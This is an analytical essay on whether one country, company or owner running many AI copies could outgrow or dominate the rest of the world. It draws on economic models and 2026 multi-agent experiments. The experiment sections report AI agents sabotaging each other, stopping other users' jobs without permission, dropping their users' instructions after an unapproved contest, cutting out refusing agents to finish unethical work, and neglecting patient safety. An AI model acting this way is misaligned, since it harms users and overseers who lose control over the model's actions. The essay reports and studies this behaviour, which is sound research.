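Once AI and robots can do all the work, countries can turn output into more workers, who produce more output. The rate of growth may then rise with the size of the economy, so that a larger economy pulls further ahead. In Forethought's simple model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches

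Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

after time t, where k sets the strength of the feedback. Suppose two economies start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only two and a half times, and the larger produces 86 per cent of the total. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, it produces 98 per cent. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it has to fail at some point, but the leader may be far ahead by then.

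Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow like one larger economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could give the United States that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar advance would give the United States about 70 per cent. (A quarter can't rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would give 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

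The leader would also have to accept a temporary loss of output, since no country makes everything it needs. If cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could also threaten a cutoff to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what a leader has to discover. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph showing that performance improved with more computing, made similar systems easier to build. Customers can train their own models on a model's answers, and buyers can take a robot apart to learn how it works. American AI companies would also compete to sell advice to German factories, which would then build the new machines in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have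 to block profitable sales on a huge scale, which would make the country poorer for a while.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected much less copying because, once AIs do the research, no human employee will know the important secrets and no human spy can join the team. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. This is a good argument about spies, but it doesn't address what followers can learn from the AI work that a leader sells abroad.

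A single company would have to grow very fast to outgrow the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, a company has $1 trillion of factories and robots and nine months left of a monopoly on the best AI. If its factories and robots double every month, it ends with $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. If they double once a year, which was Forethought's estimate for the period just after human-level AI, passing $400 trillion takes more than eight years. Forethought later judged the faster growth more plausible for AI already far beyond human level. It still considers it unlikely, though possible, that one company would outgrow the rest of the world.

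Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries claimed the rest in proportion to their output, a country with 90 per cent of world output for a few years could keep that share afterwards, even if everyone else later copied all its technology. A country with 60 per cent might be able to take nearly everything if the first to arrive could claim and hold enough, but Forethought leaves open how much they could.

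Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying. This would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power might also make the effort.

### A human-centered leader

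The leader may be a human-centered owner. The growth formula depends only on the size of an economy, and a government that wants good lives for everyone can have the best AI and most of the world's chips. That government could also claim a large share of the sun's energy first and decide how to use it later, and then the growth maximizer would be the one looking for an equivalent plan.

A human-centered leader would be more reluctant to exclude others, since the people excluded would lose medicines and cheaper goods. Forethought notes that cutting off other democracies would conflict with many American values. Exclusion would also set an alarming precedent, because if 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members of a leading bloc therefore have a selfish reason to demand binding promises before they exclude anyone.

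But a human-centered leader doesn't need to reach 99 per cent. With 60 per cent of world output and an agreement to divide space in the same proportion, it would keep 60 per cent while others benefited from its technology. However, a growth maximizer might copy that technology and then break the agreement. A human-centered leader could share medicines and farming methods widely while restricting advanced chips and its most capable AI. It would lose some sales, but far fewer than if it stopped trading entirely.

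## Many users with separate agents against one owner with many copies

A leading bloc of countries contains many owners, who want different things and don't fully trust one another. A growth maximizer may be one person who runs a million copies of the same AI. Even if both sides have equally good AI and the same total resources, the single owner may get more done, because the copies don't have to bargain with one another.

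The ninth failure on Christiano's list is a version of this problem. Suppose one AI's goal is to make paperclips and another's is to make staples, and each goal can be stated exactly. The two AIs can build a joint successor that pursues both goals, weighted by their bargaining power, and from then on act as a single agent. People who don't yet know what they want can't write down what such a successor should value, so they find it harder to merge their efforts.

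Taylor's 99 human groups don't need to coordinate with each other, because each can follow the rival's policy, but each group has to act as a unit. If ten AIs with 1 per cent each merge into a rival with 10 per cent, the other 90 owners must form nine groups of ten, and the members of each group must cooperate as closely as the merged AIs do.

### Why copies could run a larger organization

Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AI will remove the main limit on the size of companies. A larger company can spread the cost of a design over more products, but its coordination costs rise faster than its number of employees. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might disagree or mislead each other, and a thousand form 499,500. If every worker were an AI loyal to the chief executive, most of these conflicts would disappear, and the company could keep growing.

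Separate monopolies also tend to overcharge each other. Suppose one company makes all the chips and another makes all the computers, production costs nothing, and a price of p dollars sells 100 − p computers. The chipmaker earns most by charging $50 a chip. The computer maker then charges $75 and sells 25 computers, and together they earn $1,875. A single owner would supply the chips at cost, sell 50 computers at $50 and earn $2,500, a third more. Separate owners could agree on cheap chips in return for a fixed fee, but each has a reason to lie about what the chips are worth, while copies with the same goal can just ask each other.

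Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, found the argument compelling, but had worked in large companies where the main problem was that the plan was too big and complicated to understand. Loyal workers would have this problem too. Dai replied that an owner could run each division like a separate company and coordinate them only when that was worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest are a bigger problem than complexity. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Robin Hanson had said that even people with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly.

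### Four resources that users had to share

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured what people lose when each has their own agent. They wrote 77 scenarios in four simulated settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget for AI computing that can't cover all their jobs.
- Four programmers want their changes in a software release, but there isn't time to test them all.
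- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which has to move a routine appointment to fit each of them in.
- Groups of 4 to 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one of them has a special request.

In one arrangement, a single agent served everyone, while in another, each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. Both arrangements used the same model, so any difference came from how the work was organized. The researchers tested up to five models in each setting, and the table gives the results for two of Anthropic's.

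| Setting | Measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | Share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and moved patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |
| Group orders | Special request honored | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

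Larger groups did worse partly because a smaller share of their agents acted. In the computing setting, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents took some action in groups of four, compared with only 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. In the group orders, other agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message arrived.

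OpenAI's and Alibaba's models also stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so respecting other people's jobs was a disadvantage even here.

The researchers found a remedy for each setting, but none that worked in all of them. In the computing setting, they added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs strictly by value. Groups of four and eight then did better than the single agent. For the hardest software release, adding a lead without further guidance lowered Opus 5's score from 65 to 38 per cent. Telling every agent the release manager's order of priority raised the score to 97 per cent without any lead.

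In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. For the group orders, the researchers reran failed attempts but blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73 per cent of Opus 5's failures, compared with 45.5 per cent when they reran them unchanged.

Separate agents can therefore work well together if they know what matters most. But the release manager had already decided whose change mattered least, and that programmer had to accept getting nothing. Rival owners have no manager to set the order of priority, and they would fight over what it should be.

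### Whether copies share a goal

Copies of an AI may have the same character and still want incompatible things, because each has its own instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of Claude had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None knew about the others at first. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other's work.

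With Mythos 5, a newer model, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never reached a settlement. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losing copies dropped their users' instructions. That is a sensible way to settle a dispute inside one company, but if the users had been rival owners, two of them would have lost the project because their AIs agreed to a contest the owners never approved.

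Dai's argument requires each copy to put its owner's overall aim above its own task. A growth maximizer can easily give its copies such an aim, because every copy can judge its work by how much it adds to growth. A human-centered owner who wants profits, safe products and clean rivers has to explain how to trade off these goals, or different copies may pursue different ones.

Even copies with a common aim may fail to share what they know. Anthropic had groups of four copies of a model choose between two options. Each copy received only some of the facts, and the facts that all four had favored the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 copies chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. This supports Hanson's doubt, although more capable models did better at this task.

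Copies also tend to have the same idea at the same time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that had to share a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117. A single owner can sometimes fix this easily, for example by giving each copy a different number. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that groups of nine agents running a model called Sol completed an average of 7.25 of eight jobs when each agent had a different number, 6.00 when they had no numbers, and 5.12 when all nine had the same number.

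### What a team of copies forgets

A team can also neglect part of what its owner wants while doing well at the rest. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave teams and single agents tasks in which business success conflicted with ethical rules. The teams did better at business but worse at following the rules. When some agents refused to help with a client's proposal, the others stopped emailing them and finished it themselves.

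In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget, because no program could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

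A team of one manager and eight programmers, all copies of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, caught fewer cases than a single copy did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

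The researchers trace much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. These three behaviors statistically explained 84 per cent of the gap. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help.

Teams did best when one programmer became the safety lead, with the authority to change anyone's code, and the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements before dividing up the work. With both measures, teams running any of the five models did about as well on the sepsis task as a single agent. The lead made agents behave more responsibly, and the document seems to have made them more cautious.

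This weakness hurts a human-centered owner more than a growth maximizer, who loses nothing when a team forgets about patients but meets its budget. The remedy takes only one agent and one document, but the owner has to know what to write in the document, which is again harder for people who are still working out what they want.

### What the experiments can show about rival owners

Paliskara and colleagues compared separate agents with one agent that served everybody, not with an owner who had many copies. Their single agent had all the information in one place, which a million copies wouldn't have. An owner of copies also loses something by dividing the work. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* reports 180 experiments in which teams performed from 81 per cent better to 70 per cent worse than a single agent, depending on the task.

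The users in *Worse Together* faced no outside rival, and their requests left room for compromise. Their agents also had little practice working together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) expects developers to replace today's teams, which depend largely on elaborate prompts, with agents trained for teamwork. The size of the gaps in these experiments is therefore a poor forecast of future gaps. The experiments do show that groups with equally capable AI can get very different results from the same resources.

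How much this matters depends on whether the loss recurs. In the computing setting, Opus 5's separate agents achieved 47 per cent as much as its single agent. If a majority with 99 per cent of the world's resources lost 53 per cent of them once, the share held by a rival that started with 1 per cent would rise to only 2.1 per cent. But if poor coordination held the majority's growth to 4.7 per cent a year while the rival grew at 10 per cent, the rival would catch up in about 93 years.

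### Merging before people know what they want

Christiano suggests several ways for people to combine their influence without first agreeing on what it is for.

A lottery would concentrate influence in one group. Suppose 99 groups each own 1 per cent of the world, and the winner gets control of all 99. Each group's expected share is

1/99 × 99% = 1%

which is what it had before, but it has a 98 in 99 chance of ending with nothing. Owners who value every extra unit equally wouldn't mind, and would join if pooling brought any gain at all. Most people aren't like this. For an owner who needs four times as much to be twice as well off, a ticket is worth only about a hundredth of what they already have. Pooling would have to multiply everyone's resources 99-fold before this owner would join.

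A bargain made before the draw could remove most of the risk. If pooling doubled the total from 99 units to 198, the winner could give one unit to each of the 98 losers and keep 100, and nobody would end up with less than they started with. But the losers would have to trust the winner to hand over the units.

Owners could instead divide the gains from cooperation equally. Say ten owners would end up with 2 units each on their own, or 30 units in total if they worked together. Cooperation gains them 10 units, so each owner gets 1 extra, for a total of 3. This suits flexible influence because money is easy to divide and nobody has to explain what it is for. But only the owners know how well they would have done alone. If each claims they would have had 3.5 units, the claims add up to 35, more than the 30 available. AIs that could inspect each other's plans might settle such disputes, if their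 owners allowed it.

Votes to block certain uses would help people who don't know what they want but do know what they would never accept. The number of objections needed to block a plan can't be too low or too high. If any one of 99 groups can block a plan, and each independently objects to 1 per cent of plans, only 37 per cent of plans survive. Requiring ten objections would let nearly all of these plans through, but nine groups with a serious complaint couldn't stop anything. The sepsis experiment also suggests that when every group can object, each may leave the checking to the others, so the groups would need to appoint somebody to do it.

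A trusted third party could act for all of them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six language models in games where each player gains by exploiting the others. In one game, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 3. Left to themselves, the models consistently refused to cooperate. Suppose a mediator offers to play on behalf of anyone who signs up, announcing that it will cooperate only if both players sign up. If one player has signed up, the other gets 2 by signing up too and at most 1 by staying out, so even a selfish player should sign up.

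Mediators and binding contracts produced more cooperation than repeated play or reputations did. Both mechanisms also work for selfish agents, so growth maximizers could use them just as well. A mediator for 99 groups could use its power to rob them unless they could check what it was going to do.

Dividing the gains seems the most useful of these methods for ordinary business, because people risk the least with it. It doesn't work for things that can't be divided, such as the decision to go to war. For those, the owners would need votes or a mediator.

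### Stopping a minority instead of copying it

Christiano points out that a majority doesn't have to match everything a minority does, because it can also stop the minority. The majority could refuse to sell the minority chips, tax its profits, inspect its laboratories or, as a last resort, use force. Stopping the minority is the best answer to plans that the majority can't or won't copy, such as releasing a plague. But this also depends on coordination, because everyone benefits whether or not they helped.

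Suppose every dollar spent on stopping the rival saves the majority ten dollars in total. A single owner with 99 per cent of the world would spend that dollar. If the majority consists of 99 equal groups, a group that spends a dollar saves itself only about ten cents. Each group would rather let the others pay, and if all of them reason this way, nobody stops the rival.

The groups could sign a contract that takes effect only if all 99 join. Each would then pay a dollar and save ten. But any group could refuse to sign until the others bribed it. If 90 signatures were enough, no single group could block the contract, but a group that expected 90 others to sign would save about nine dollars without paying anything.

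Punishing groups that don't contribute would solve this if somebody were willing to do it. Tewolde and colleagues describe people who contribute their own share but leave the punishing to others as second-order free riders. Within a country, the government solves the problem by taxing everyone and paying the police. No authority can tax and police the most powerful states, so they would have to agree to restrain the growth maximizers among their own companies, which may be the ones that bring them the most money and power.
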